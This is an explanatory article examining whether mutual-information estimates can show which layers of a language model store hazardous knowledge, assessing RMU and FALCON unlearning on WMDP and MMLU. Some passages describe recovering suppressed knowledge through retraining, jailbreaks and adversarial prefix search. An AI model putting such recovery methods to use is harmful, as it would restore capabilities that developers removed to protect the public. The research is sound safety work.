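# Can mutual information estimates reliably locate dangerous knowledge in a neural network?

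## What it means to locate dangerous knowledge in a model

In neural network research, localization is the attempt to identify which parts of a trained model hold a particular piece of knowledge. It matters for AI safety because large language models learn some things from their training text that could help a person cause mass harm. Developers would like to remove that knowledge without retraining the model from scratch, so they have to decide which parts to edit. Some recent methods estimate mutual information, a statistical measure of how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, at each layer and use the estimates to choose which layer to edit.

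### Layers, positions and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, or blocks, each with an attention part and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), also called a feed-forward network. The attention part has several heads. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes how each head weighs the current and earlier token positions, gathers information from them and writes the result to the current position. The MLP works on each position separately. If the name of a virus is at position 3 and the model is predicting the word after position 12, only attention can carry information about the name to position 12.

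Neither part overwrites its input. Each block adds its output to a running representation, which *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for non-specialists, calls the residual stream. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) writes the stream as a sum, which in slightly simpler notation is

$$h^{(\ell)} = h^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(a^{(k)} + m^{(k)}\right)$$

Here $h^{(\ell)}$ is the vector at one token position after layer $\ell$, $h^{(0)}$ is the token's starting vector, $a^{(k)}$ is what the attention heads of layer $k$ add, and $m^{(k)}$ is what its MLP adds. After the last layer the model turns the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

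Knowledge is harder to locate because each layer adds its output to a running sum. The vector after layer 20 includes everything that layers 1 to 19 added, so a measurement at layer 20 can pick up knowledge that layer 6 supplied.

The 6.9-billion-parameter models in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtering hazardous text out of training data, have 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers. A 100-token prompt therefore produces 3,200 vectors, or about 13 million numbers, counting only the residual stream after each layer.

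### Activations and weights

Those 13 million numbers are activations, which the model computes anew for each prompt. The weights are the 6.9 billion numbers that training fixed, and they stay the same for every prompt. Only the weights persist between prompts, so a fact that the model can produce in answer to a future prompt must be in them. The fact shows up in the activations only when a prompt elicits it. An activation also belongs to a specific layer and token position, while a weight belongs to a layer and a component and is applied at every position.

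A method can suppress unwanted content in a model's outputs without removing it from the weights. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores a small set of directions in activation space that correspond to unwanted content. When a query resembles that content, the system rotates the activations at one layer away from the matching direction. It changes no weights, and the authors state that the content stays in the parameters. Anyone who holds the weights can switch the rotation off.

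The best evidence suggests that facts are stored mainly in the MLP weights. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) summarizes work that treats MLPs as key–value stores, in which a pattern in the incoming vector acts as a key and the MLP adds the content associated with it. *Consistency-Aware Editing for Entity-level Unlearning in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in one experiment, disabling the MLPs reduced the measured causal effect on the model's answers much more than disabling attention did. *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (2026) examines single MLP neurons in the open-weight model Qwen2.5-7B. Multiplying one such neuron's output by a negative factor left the model much less able to retrieve facts about one entity, while it still wrote fluently and its recall of other entities stayed near normal. The effect was weaker in other model families.

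These last two results are about named entities such as Paris. Knowing how to carry out a laboratory procedure requires a whole domain of facts and skills, and experiments on entities do not establish that a model stores a whole domain in such a compact place.

### Hazardous knowledge and its proxies

Researchers can't responsibly publish a test of the knowledge they most want to remove, so they use proxies. The usual one is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions (1,273 on biology, 1,987 on cybersecurity and 408 on chemistry), each with four options, so guessing earns 25%. The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of hazardous knowledge but leave out the most sensitive material. According to Li and colleagues, a model with a low score probably lacks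 what a malicious user would need, but a model with a high score is not necessarily dangerous, because it may be unable to combine the pieces into a working sequence of steps.

The label "hazardous" is noisy. In *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, Easley and Farquhar (2025) checked a sample of 128 WMDP-Cyber questions by hand and judged that 20 of them, about 16%, did not test dangerous knowledge. One asks which command changes a file's permissions, and another asks what one uses to compress files. If the sample was random, the share of such questions in the whole cyber set is probably between 10% and 23%, by one team's judgement of what is dangerous. A perfect edit should therefore leave the score above 25%. For a model that started at 58%, Easley and Farquhar put the ideal score near 30%, or 37% if the model had all the harmless questions right.

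The biology questions have a different flaw. In a test described in *Deep Ignorance*, three language models saw only the answer options, and all three chose correctly on 405 of the 1,273 questions, almost a third. A model trained on unfiltered data scored 73% on those 405 questions and 43% on the other 868, which suggests that part of a WMDP-Bio score reflects skill at spotting the option that looks right.

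Researchers usually use MMLU, a general multiple-choice exam, to check that an edit has not damaged the rest of the model. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced the exam with 57 subjects and at least 100 test questions in each. Non-specialist crowd workers scored 34.5%, and the estimate for experts was 89.8%. People tend to quote one average over its 14,042 questions, but *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026), a statistical audit, concludes that the exam does not measure one interchangeable ability. This matters for unlearning because a steady average can hide a large loss in one subject.

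### Unlearning, and why an editor wants a location

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it no longer has chosen knowledge but keeps the rest. Ideally, the resulting model behaves like one trained from scratch without the unwanted data. An editor uses a forget set of texts containing the knowledge to remove and a retain set containing knowledge to keep. For biology, Li and colleagues used the research papers behind the WMDP questions as the forget set. Their retain set was Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, because their method worked better when the two sets clearly differed in content. These choices define what counts as hazardous or harmless, both for the edit and for any measurement made on the same texts.

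Their method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), adjusts the weights so that the activations for forget-set text, at one layer, move towards a large random vector, while the activations for retain-set text stay where they were. It updates the weights of only three layers. On Zephyr-7B, an open-weight chat model, Li and colleagues obtained these accuracies:

| Test | Before (%) | After (%) |
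|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio | 63.7 | 31.2 |
| WMDP-Cyber | 44.0 | 28.2 |
| MMLU, all subjects | 58.1 | 57.1 |
| MMLU, college biology | 68.1 | 63.2 |
| MMLU, virology | 52.4 | 25.9 |
| MMLU, computer security | 65.0 | 45.0 |

The overall MMLU score fell by one point, while virology fell to the level of guessing. With 57 subjects of equal weight, a 26.5-point drop in one of them would lower the average by less than half a point, so it would hardly show in the overall score. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the edit removed too much.

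The first reason to locate dangerous knowledge is to edit it selectively. If hazardous virology and introductory virology depend on different weights, an editor who could tell them apart could change only the hazardous ones. Entanglement, the overlap between forget-set and retain-set activations at a layer, makes this difficult. In *FALCON*, Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) attribute entanglement to knowledge being spread over many layers and features. They also object that existing methods choose where to edit by grid search, trying many settings and keeping the best, and they propose mutual information as a more principled guide.

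The other reason to locate dangerous knowledge is durability, since someone who edits the weights that store it might hope to leave less to recover. Li and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that try to predict the right answer from a model's activations, on models that had gone through RMU. At every layer the probes did only slightly better than chance. Yet when the team applied RMU to Mistral-7B, the model on which Zephyr-7B is based, and then trained it further on the cybersecurity forget set, its performance came back. The forget set contains the material, so the further training could have taught it afresh. Still, the team had already conceded that an edit to three layers "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". Pan and Wang (2026), in *ICCU*, similarly argue that weight-editing methods in general often suppress behaviour and leave the underlying knowledge open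 to recovery.

### Mutual information, with a worked example

Mutual information (MI) is the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For two variables $X$ and $Y$ that take separate values,

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\,\log_2 \frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)}$$

where $p(x,y)$ is the probability of seeing $x$ and $y$ together, and $p(x)$ and $p(y)$ are their separate probabilities. With a base-2 logarithm the answer comes out in bits. With the natural logarithm it comes out in nats, and one bit is 0.693 nats. MI is zero when the variables are independent and positive otherwise.

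Suppose someone runs 100 prompts through a model, half of them about a hazardous topic, and records for each prompt whether one number in the activation at some layer is high or low.

| | Number high | Number low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous prompt | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless prompt | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

If topic and activation were independent, each of the four cells would hold about 25 prompts, a probability of 0.25. A cell with 40 prompts contributes 0.40 × log₂(0.40/0.25) = 0.271, and a cell with 10 contributes 0.10 × log₂(0.10/0.25) = −0.132. There are two of each, so, taking the counts as exact probabilities, the MI is 2 × 0.271 − 2 × 0.132 = 0.278 bits. When half the prompts are hazardous, the uncertainty about whether a prompt is hazardous is one bit, so observing the activation removes about 28% of it.

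An equivalent formula uses entropy, written $H$, which is the uncertainty in a variable measured in bits:

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) - H(X,Y)$$

In the example, this gives 1 + 1 − 1.722 = 0.278 again. Hu and colleagues use this form, but their $X$ and $Y$ are the forget-set and retain-set activations rather than the topic and activation in the table.

An editor would want to know several things that the 0.278 bits don't measure. The MI would be the same if the number were high for harmless prompts and low for hazardous ones. It would also be the same if the number merely responded to Latin species names, which are common in the hazardous prompts, or if no later layer used it. The example is also far easier than the real case, where an activation has thousands of coordinates that each vary continuously. Even splitting each of 4,096 coordinates into high and low would produce a table with 2⁴⁰⁹⁶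 columns, too many to fill by counting. Researchers therefore have to estimate MI by indirect methods, which introduce their own errors.

### The argument in four premises

The case for trusting an MI estimate to show where to remove dangerous knowledge needs all of the following to hold:

1. The MI that researchers measure is a quantity that tracks where the model stores the knowledge.
2. Their estimate of it is accurate enough to rank the layers correctly.
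3. The information they find at the chosen layer is information that the model uses when it answers.
4. Editing at that layer removes the knowledge better than editing elsewhere.

Any one of these can fail while the others hold. Hu and colleagues choose the layer where the MI between forget-set and retain-set activations is lowest, reasoning that the two kinds of knowledge overlap least there. This concerns how easily one can separate the two sets at a layer, and showing that the layer stores the knowledge takes a further argument. Even if the quantity is the right one, the estimate may be too rough. If two layers truly differ by 0.05 bits and each estimate is typically off by 0.2 bits, ranking them is little better than guessing. A perfectly accurate estimate could still register information that is present in the activations but plays no part in the model's answer. And someone could edit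 a layer that both stores and uses the knowledge, and the knowledge could still return because other weights held a second copy.

Premise 4 can also be true when premise 1 is false. An edit at a layer where forget-set and retain-set activations barely overlap might do little collateral damage because the two are easy to tell apart there, even if the model stores the knowledge elsewhere. Showing where the knowledge is stored therefore requires evidence beyond a good score after an MI-guided edit.

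## Which mutual information is being measured

The first premise requires the MI that researchers estimate at a layer to track where the model stores the knowledge. Whether it does depends on which two variables the MI is measured between. Researchers in unlearning and safety use at least four different pairs and call the result "mutual information" in each case. Each pair defines a different estimand, the true quantity that an estimate approximates.

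| Name | Formula | What its exact value would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Forget–retain MI | $I(F;R)$ | How well a forget-set activation predicts the retain-set activation paired with it |
| Label MI | $I(Y;H)$ | How well an ideal reader of a layer's activations could tell a label or an answer |
| Feature MI | $I(Y;s)$ | How well an ideal reader of one neuron or feature could tell the label |
| Weight–fact MI | $I(\theta;Y)$ | How well an ideal reader of the weights could tell which version of a fact the training text contained |

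Estimation adds its own errors, but a better estimator won't help if even the exact value of the quantity would not show where knowledge is stored.

### Forget–retain MI and overlap

Hu and colleagues choose a layer by its forget–retain MI, whose formula contains a joint entropy, $H(F,R)$, that is undefined until someone pairs each forget-set activation with a retain-set activation. Height and weight pair naturally because every person has both, but a virology paper has no natural counterpart among Wikipedia articles. If someone draws the two texts independently, their activations are also independent, so the true MI is exactly zero at every layer and any differences between layers are estimation error. Pairing texts deliberately, such as a hazardous paper on a virus with an introductory article on the same virus, would make the MI meaningful, but it would measure how far the two activations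 reflect their shared subject.

Hu and colleagues want the MI to express overlap, but it measures dependence. Suppose each activation is a single number. If the forget-set and retain-set numbers are both spread evenly between 0 and 1 and are independent of each other, the two sets overlap completely and the MI is zero. If each retain-set number equals the forget-set number it is paired with plus 10, the sets don't overlap at all and the MI is as high as it can be.

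The MI between an activation and a label recording which set its text came from does measure overlap. With equal numbers of texts in the two sets, it equals the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the sets' activation distributions, which is 0 bits when the distributions are identical and 1 bit when they don't overlap. To find the least entangled layer, an editor would look for the highest value of this quantity, whereas Hu and colleagues look for the lowest value of theirs.

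### Why label MI cannot peak in the middle of a network

The true label MI of a full layer state, meaning the vectors at all token positions together, cannot start low and peak in the middle or near the end of the network. Curves of "information" by layer often have that shape, and readers may mistake the peak for the place where the model keeps the knowledge.

1. The prompt fixes the label. Whether a prompt is about a hazardous topic depends only on its words. The same goes for the right answer to a factual question, since a prompt that asks for the atomic number of magnesium has only one right answer, 12. The MI between prompt and label is therefore the whole entropy of the label, $H(Y)$.
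2. Each full layer state is a function of the full layer state before it. The weights are constants in that function.
3. Processing cannot add information. Anyone who has $Z$ can compute $f(Z)$, so $f(Z)$ cannot reveal anything about $Y$ that $Z$ does not. This is the data-processing inequality, $I(Y;f(Z)) \le I(Y;Z)$.
4. Applying it layer by layer, with $H^{(\ell)}$ for the full state after layer $\ell$, gives

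$$H(Y) \ge I(Y;H^{(0)}) \ge I(Y;H^{(1)}) \ge \dots \ge I(Y;H^{(L)})$$

5. If no two prompts produce the same state, someone could in principle work back from the state to the prompt. The prompt is then a function of the state, the inequality also holds in the other direction, and every term equals $H(Y)$.

In the earlier example of 100 prompts, half of them hazardous, the true MI between the label and the full state would therefore be 1 bit at every layer. The figure of 0.278 bits came from recording only whether one number was high or low.

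Step 1 can look wrong because, in the everyday sense, a model that completes "The atomic number of magnesium is" adds information that the prompt lacked. In terms of MI, the lookup is only calculation, because the weights are the same for every prompt. Label MI is therefore a poor guide to stored knowledge, since it measures only what varies from prompt to prompt.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues made this argument about BERT, an earlier language model, in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). They concluded that BERT's representations contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence itself, and so doubted whether looking for grammar in representations made sense at all. Their proof assumed that no two sentences give the same vector, which they called a mild assumption because there are only countably many sentences but uncountably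 many vectors.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar assumption for the kind of transformer that generates text. ("Injective" means one-to-one.) The proof treats the squared distance between two different prompts' last-token vectors as a function of the weights. If the model's activation functions are smooth enough, this function is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so small that a random draw has probability zero of landing in it. The paper rules out the first case by constructing one set of weights that gives the two prompts different vectors. Randomly initialized weights therefore give them different vectors with probability one, and the paper proves that gradient descent never moves the weights to a point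 where the distance is zero.

They also looked for collisions in existing models. Among 100,000 prompts, or about 5 billion pairs, no two had the same last-token vector at any layer they examined. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closest pair was 0.001 apart after the first layer, 0.129 halfway through the network and 0.620 after the last layer. The threshold for a collision was 0.000001. Their recovery algorithm reconstructed 100 prompts of 20 tokens each without error from the states at one layer of GPT-2 Small.

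The theorem is about real numbers, while computers round, and someone could create collisions on purpose by giving two tokens identical starting vectors. Rounding matters little in practice, as Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions even after compressing the weights to 4 bits each. The vectors also have more than enough capacity to distinguish prompts. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each can hold 65,536 bits, while a 100-token prompt from a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens carries at most about 1,500. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) notes that a transformer's components can map different vectors to the same output, so the model is invertible only for inputs it could actually receive. This restricted result is enough for localization experiments because they use real prompts.

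The biggest problem for localization is that the theorem holds at random initialization. An untrained network, which has no knowledge of viruses, has the same label MI at every layer as a fully trained one. Exact label MI would therefore fail to distinguish a model that has the knowledge from one that lacks it, or to single out a layer.

The same problem affects audits of unlearning. In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) label each text by whether it belongs to the data a model should have forgotten (the forget set), and ask how much information about that label remains in the model's representations. The text alone determines the label, so the true MI would be at its maximum even in a model that had never seen the forget set. In practice, Goel and colleagues measure how well simple probes can predict the label, which is a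 different and more informative quantity. They found that probes could still predict it after unlearning, but this would show leftover knowledge only if the probes did better than they do on a model trained without the forget set.

The exact forget–retain MI between full states cannot rise with depth either, because both activations pass through the same layers. Hu and colleagues report that layer 7 was the least entangled by their estimates. Exact full-state values could not rise after layer 7, so the dip must come from how they summarized the activations or from error in the estimates.

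### The exception at a single token position

Researchers often study the vector at one position, usually the last token, where true MI can rise from one layer to the next. Attention makes this vector also depend on earlier positions, so step 2 of the argument fails. Suppose every prompt has the same length, names a virus and ends in a question mark. Before the first layer, the vector at the question mark is the same for every prompt, so its MI with any label about the virus is zero. Once attention has brought in information from the virus's name, the MI is positive. Other summaries, such as an average over positions or a few principal components, can also lose information at one layer and regain it at a later one.

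This exception doesn't explain why a curve for the last token would climb until layer 15. Nikolaou and colleagues found that the last-token vectors of different prompts already differed after the first layer. For those prompts, one layer of attention was enough to bring the true MI at the last position up to its maximum, even if the differences that carried it were tiny. If the curve keeps climbing after that, either the estimates are wrong or the information is getting easier to extract.

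### What the estimates respond to

An older dispute shows how an MI estimate can change while the true value stays the same. In 2017, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that a network in training first gains information about its inputs and then loses some of it, and they proposed that this loss explains why networks do well on new data. In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe et al. (2018) repeated the experiment with 4,096 equally likely input patterns, estimating MI by sorting each neuron's output into 30 bins. The rise and fall appeared when the neurons used the tanh function, which flattens out at both ends, but not when they used ReLU, which flattens out at only one end. They also noted that for continuous inputs, the true MI between the input and a noise-free layer is generally infinite, so binned estimates are finite only because of the bins, which aren't part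 of the network.

*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) completed the explanation. With 4,096 equally likely inputs, the true MI stays at 12 bits (8.3 nats) throughout training, so the reported changes had to be estimation error. With smaller bins, the curves flattened towards that constant. The coarse bins had picked up clustering, because during training the network placed inputs of the same class closer together until many of them shared a bin.

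An MI curve over layers can lead to the same mistake. Bins, added noise and smoothing all set a resolution, and the estimate reflects how many inputs remain distinguishable at that resolution. Saxe and colleagues describe a family of linear networks that compute exactly the same function but have different MI values when noise is added to their layers. Multiplying one layer's output by ten and dividing the next layer's weights by ten leaves the network's answers unchanged, but an estimate using fixed-width bins would be higher at the enlarged layer. Clustering is a real property and may well matter to someone editing the network, but it is not evidence that the layer stores anything.

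### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a definition that fits the everyday idea of information better. Usable information is what a limited class of predictors, $\mathcal{V}$, can extract:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal V}(Y) - H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X)$$

Here $H_{\mathcal V}(Y \mid X)$ is the lowest average surprise that any predictor in the class can reach given $X$, where surprise is minus the logarithm of the probability the predictor assigned to the true answer. $H_{\mathcal V}(Y)$ is the same quantity without $X$. Usable information equals MI if the class contains every possible function, but if the class contains only linear probes, usable information is what the best linear probe can extract.

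Unlike MI, usable information can increase through computation. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. It has the same MI with the sender's plans as the plain text does, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. A reader with limited computing power learns almost nothing from it until someone decrypts it.

Looking up a fact can have the same effect. In the invented example below, a prompt names one of four chemical elements, and the label is whether that element is a gas at room temperature. The state has two numbers that identify the element, and an MLP then writes a third number.

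| Element named | State before the MLP | Number the MLP adds | Gas? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sodium | 0, 0 | 0 | No |
| Neon | 0, 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Chlorine | 1, 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Iron | 1, 1 | 0 | No |

If the four prompts are equally likely, the label has 1 bit of entropy. The first two numbers identify the element, so the MI between state and label is 1 bit both before and after the MLP. For a linear probe (here, logistic regression), the usable information before the MLP is 0 bits. The two gases sit at opposite corners of a square, so no straight line separates them from the two solids, and the probe's best prediction is 50% for every prompt. The MLP adds a third number that lets the probe read the label directly, which raises the usable information to 1 bit.

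The third number comes from the MLP's weights, which contain the fact. A jump in usable information from one layer to the next therefore suggests where the model retrieves a fact, but doesn't prove it, because attention may have copied the answer from another position where an earlier layer had already retrieved it. A probe with enough training examples can also learn the fact itself, which is why probing experiments need controls. Linear probes also only approximate the model's later layers, which are not linear.

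The same table shows how feature MI can miss information that features carry jointly. Knowing only one of the two numbers leaves the probability of a gas at 50%, so each number has zero MI with the label even though the pair determines the label. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (Upadhyaya and Sikdar, 2026) measured feature MI in three chat models across eight languages, using features from sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned set. For each feature at the last token of a prompt, the paper estimated the MI with a label for whether the model's response was harmful. The five strongest features for harmful responses and the five strongest for harmless ones had almost no MI with the label in early layers. In Qwen and Gemma, both signals peaked in the last third of the layers in all eight languages.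 In Llama, they did so in five.

Upadhyaya and Sikdar find that no single early feature predicts the response well, and they infer that safety computation does not begin in the early layers. That inference goes further than the evidence, because the early layers may still carry everything needed to predict the response, spread over many features. Their label also mixes knowledge with willingness, since a model that refuses to explain a procedure and a model that has never learned it both give harmless responses.

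Probing studies have reached different conclusions about which layers contain facts. *Is Bigger and Deeper Always Better?* (2023), a study of LLaMA 2, concludes that factual knowledge is "mainly located in the upper layers", with the most in the last layer. *Layerwise Recall and the Geometry of Interwoven Knowledge in LLMs* (2025) used linear regression to predict numerical attributes from activations and got high scores at intermediate layers. The score was R², the share of variance that the regression explains. Xu and colleagues show that R² is, up to scale, a form of usable information. The two studies set different tasks, and each may be right about where its own method could read the facts. Neither result shows where the facts are stored, because the activation vector at a late layer includes everything that earlier layers added. Since the prompt already names the element or the city,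 scores rise towards their peak because the facts become more accessible.

The choice of reader affects the answer in other ways. *How Large Language Models Encode Context Knowledge?* (2024) switched from probe accuracy to usable information because accuracy barely differed between the layers of LLaMA 2. The amount of training data also matters. Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, define a measure for a reader that has seen only a limited number of examples. This measure can be negative, because a reader with little data may infer a false pattern from a long vector and predict worse than it would without one. In their experiments with very little data, BERT's vectors were less informative than a simple categorical variable. A probe-based figure therefore depends on the layer, the type of probe and the size of the labelled set, so layers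 can be meaningfully compared only when the other two are held fixed.

### The MI between weights and a fact

None of the activation-based quantities asks what would have been different if the model had learned something else. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from that question. Their example is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 (the right answer) or 1949. Let $Y$ be the answer, $\theta$ the weights after training and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning. By their definition, unlearning has fully removed the fact if and only if

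$$I(U(\theta);Y) = 0$$

The weights count as random here because they depend on $Y$, since training text that gave 1949 would have produced different weights. They also depend on chance, such as the order of the training examples. That variation is harmless, but the definition rules out any difference that would reveal which year was in the training text. Deeb and Roger restrict the definition to questions whose answer is practically impossible to guess, because a model could work out from general knowledge that the organization is not a million years old.

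Weight–fact MI is the closest of the four to what people mean by "stored". It is zero for an untrained network and for a model retrained without the fact, whereas label MI is at its maximum in both. It also stays the same, as it should, when a developer redirects activations without changing the weights. And it explains how a model can still contain knowledge that a probe doesn't find. Probes fail on models edited with RMU, but Deeb and Roger point out that people can still extract the knowledge with jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. Saxe and colleagues remarked in 2018 that treating the trained weights as the random variable might avoid infinite or arbitrary values.

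The definition extends to a single layer as $I(\theta_\ell;Y)$, where $\theta_\ell$ are that layer's weights. The data-processing argument does not imply any ordering of these values across layers, since the weights of layer 20 are not a function of the weights of layer 6. The values could be high at one layer and zero at the next, and localization requires that they can differ in this way.

Even an exact value of this quantity would be hard to use. Training adjusts every layer in response to the text, so changing 1948 to 1949 in the text probably leaves a faint statistical trace in all of them, most of it useless for answering questions. Two layers might also hold a fact jointly, as the two numbers in the table of elements do, so that neither reveals it alone. Or each might hold a full copy, in which case wiping one leaves $I(U(\theta);Y)$ as high as before. For safety, the relevant amount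 is what a capable attacker could extract from the weights, which is again usable information, with the attacker in place of the probe. Deeb and Roger test for this by retraining the edited model on some of the facts and using its accuracy on the others as a stand-in for MI. High accuracy means the MI must be high, but accuracy near chance only makes a low MI likely.

The greater difficulty is that MI is a property of a distribution over pairs of weights and answers, and a developer has only one such pair, the trained model's weights and the answer 1948. Nobody could estimate the correlation between height and weight from one person. A direct estimate would require training many models, half on text that gives 1948 and half on text that gives 1949, and then testing whether someone could tell from a new model's weights which text it had seen. This is far too expensive for models with billions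 of weights.

An easier approach is to use many facts in one model and treat each fact as a separate draw, as Deeb and Roger in effect do. This works only if the model stores the facts in similar ways. One of their datasets consists of randomly generated names and birth years, so every fact could have been different. But the model has to learn these facts in extra training, and Deeb and Roger warn that facts learned this way may be easier to unlearn than facts from the original training. Hazardous knowledge fits this approach even less well. A laboratory procedure has to agree with the rest of biology, so a plausible alternative is harder to invent than an alternative birth year. For the same reason, a model that keeps its general knowledge of biology might reconstruct part of the procedure even after a perfect removal.

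## How mutual information has been used to choose where to edit

FALCON, an unlearning method that Hu and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, uses mutual information to choose which layer of a language model to edit. As far as they know, no earlier unlearning method did this. Other researchers use mutual information to check how much information is left after an edit, or to rank the features within a layer.

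### How FALCON selects a layer

The selection happens before any weights change:

1. Hu and colleagues run samples of the forget and retain texts through the model and record the activations at every layer. The forget texts belong to the biology and cybersecurity parts of WMDP. The retain texts come from WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles.
2. They shorten the activation vectors with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which the vectors vary most. They keep enough directions to cover 95% of the variance.
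3. They estimate how densely the shortened vectors fill each region of space. Their method, kernel density estimation, puts a smooth Gaussian bump on each sample vector and averages the bumps.
4. From the densities they compute the entropy of the forget activations, of the retain activations and of the two jointly, and combine them as $I(F;R) = H(F) + H(R) - H(F,R)$.
5. They do this for each pair of text sets, add up the results and choose the layer with the lowest total.

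For $N$ sample vectors $a_1, \dots, a_N$ with $d$ components each, the density estimate in step 3 is

$$\hat p(a) = \frac{1}{N h^d}\sum_{n=1}^{N} K\!\left(\frac{a-a_n}{h}\right), \qquad h = \sigma N^{-1/(d+4)}$$

Here $K$ is the Gaussian bump, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the data, and $h$, the bandwidth, is the width of the bumps. The paper prints $h$ where a density in $d$ dimensions needs $h^d$, presumably a typo. The formula for $h$ is Scott's rule, a rule of thumb that widens the bumps as the number of dimensions grows. FALCON's estimator doesn't use a trained critic network, so objections to neural MI estimators don't automatically apply to it, though it has its own biases.

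The PCA step limits what the score can detect because it keeps the directions along which the activations vary most, whatever the cause. Formatting and sentence length might account for much of the variance, while the difference between a harmless and a hazardous protocol might account for very little. The knowledge of interest could then lie in the 5% of variance that PCA discards.

With two hazardous domains, the total in step 5 is

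$$I^{(\ell)} = I(F_{\text{bio}};R) + I(F_{\text{cyber}};R) + \eta\, I(F_{\text{bio}};F_{\text{cyber}})$$

where $\eta$ sets the weight of the last term. Hu and colleagues write that the layer they choose also has higher entanglement between the biology and cybersecurity texts, which they count as an advantage because one edit can then serve both. But if $\eta$ is positive, choosing the lowest total favours layers where that entanglement is low.

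This procedure does not require the model to contain any knowledge of biology. Applying all five steps to a network with random weights would still produce a lowest-scoring layer.

### How FALCON edits the chosen layer

After choosing a layer, FALCON changes the weights so that forget-set activations move towards a new target direction. RMU, the earlier method from Li and colleagues, uses a random vector as its target. FALCON also starts from a random vector, but reduces its components along the main directions of the model's activations, to move the hazardous material somewhere the model rarely uses. A contrastive loss makes forget-set activations more similar to the target and less similar to the original model's activations. A second loss keeps retain-set activations pointing in the same direction as before.

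The two losses can pull the weights in opposite directions. When they do, FALCON removes the part of the forget gradient that works against the retain gradient:

$$g_F' = g_F - \frac{g_F \cdot g_R}{\lVert g_R \rVert^2}\, g_R$$

If the model had two weights, its retain gradient might be (0, 1) and its forget gradient (1, −1). The forget gradient would then undo the retain gradient's change to the second weight. The formula changes the forget gradient to (1, 0), so it no longer affects the second weight.

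Hu and colleagues use MI only to choose which layer to edit. They fix the layer at the start and don't recompute the score during the edit, because they expect small updates to leave the model's overall distribution of knowledge much as it was after pre-training.

### What the edit achieved

Hu and colleagues tested FALCON on three open-weight chat models with 6 to 7 billion parameters. For each method, they prioritized keeping the MMLU score close to its original value and reported the best removal they achieved under that condition.

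| Model | Edit | WMDP-Bio (%) | WMDP-Cyber (%) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | None | 63.7 | 43.8 | 58.1 |
| | RMU | 34.5 | 28.9 | 57.4 |
| | FALCON | 26.7 | 25.3 | 57.4 |
| Yi-6B-Chat | None | 65.4 | 42.6 | 61.8 |
| | RMU | 50.8 | 33.5 | 59.6 |
| | FALCON | 27.7 | 25.3 | 60.3 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | None | 66.9 | 41.9 | 59.7 |
| | RMU | 34.1 | 25.5 | 57.4 |
| | FALCON | 28.0 | 24.3 | 57.9 |

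FALCON brought every WMDP score close to the 25% expected from guessing and lowered MMLU by at most two points. Its lead over RMU is largest on Yi. The size of its lead on Mistral depends on the version of the paper, because RMU's biology score is 31.1% in the first version and 34.1% in the later one.

FALCON's edit also resisted attacks on the finished model. Hu and colleagues ran an automated search for text that, when placed before a question, would make the model answer correctly again. This raised RMU's biology score on Yi from 50.8% to 58.5%, but FALCON's only from 27.7% to 28.1%. Reading predictions off the intermediate layers also recovered little. Neither attack involves retraining the weights, which is how Li and colleagues had recovered the cybersecurity knowledge that RMU suppressed.

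Yi's overall MMLU score fell by 1.6 points after the edit, but its computer security score fell from 72% to 23%, slightly below chance. Virology fell from 47% to 31%, high-school biology from 78% to 68% and professional medicine from 67% to 58%. MMLU's computer security questions are ordinary exam material, so the edit removed far more than dangerous knowledge.

This damage shows a limit of the selection step as well as the edit. The score compares hazardous texts with general Wikipedia articles, which differ from them in vocabulary, format and subject. A layer can easily separate the two without separating hazardous virology from introductory virology, the distinction a selective edit needs. An editor would have to put introductory virology in the retain set to find a layer that makes this distinction.

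### Whether the choice of layer contributed

The gap between FALCON and RMU can't be credited to MI, because Hu and colleagues placed RMU at the same layer. They say in their appendix that they chose RMU's layer using both Li and colleagues' findings and their own MI results, which consistently pointed to layer 7. The comparison is therefore between two editing methods at roughly the same location. The methods also differ in how much they edit, since FALCON changes one layer and RMU changes at least three.

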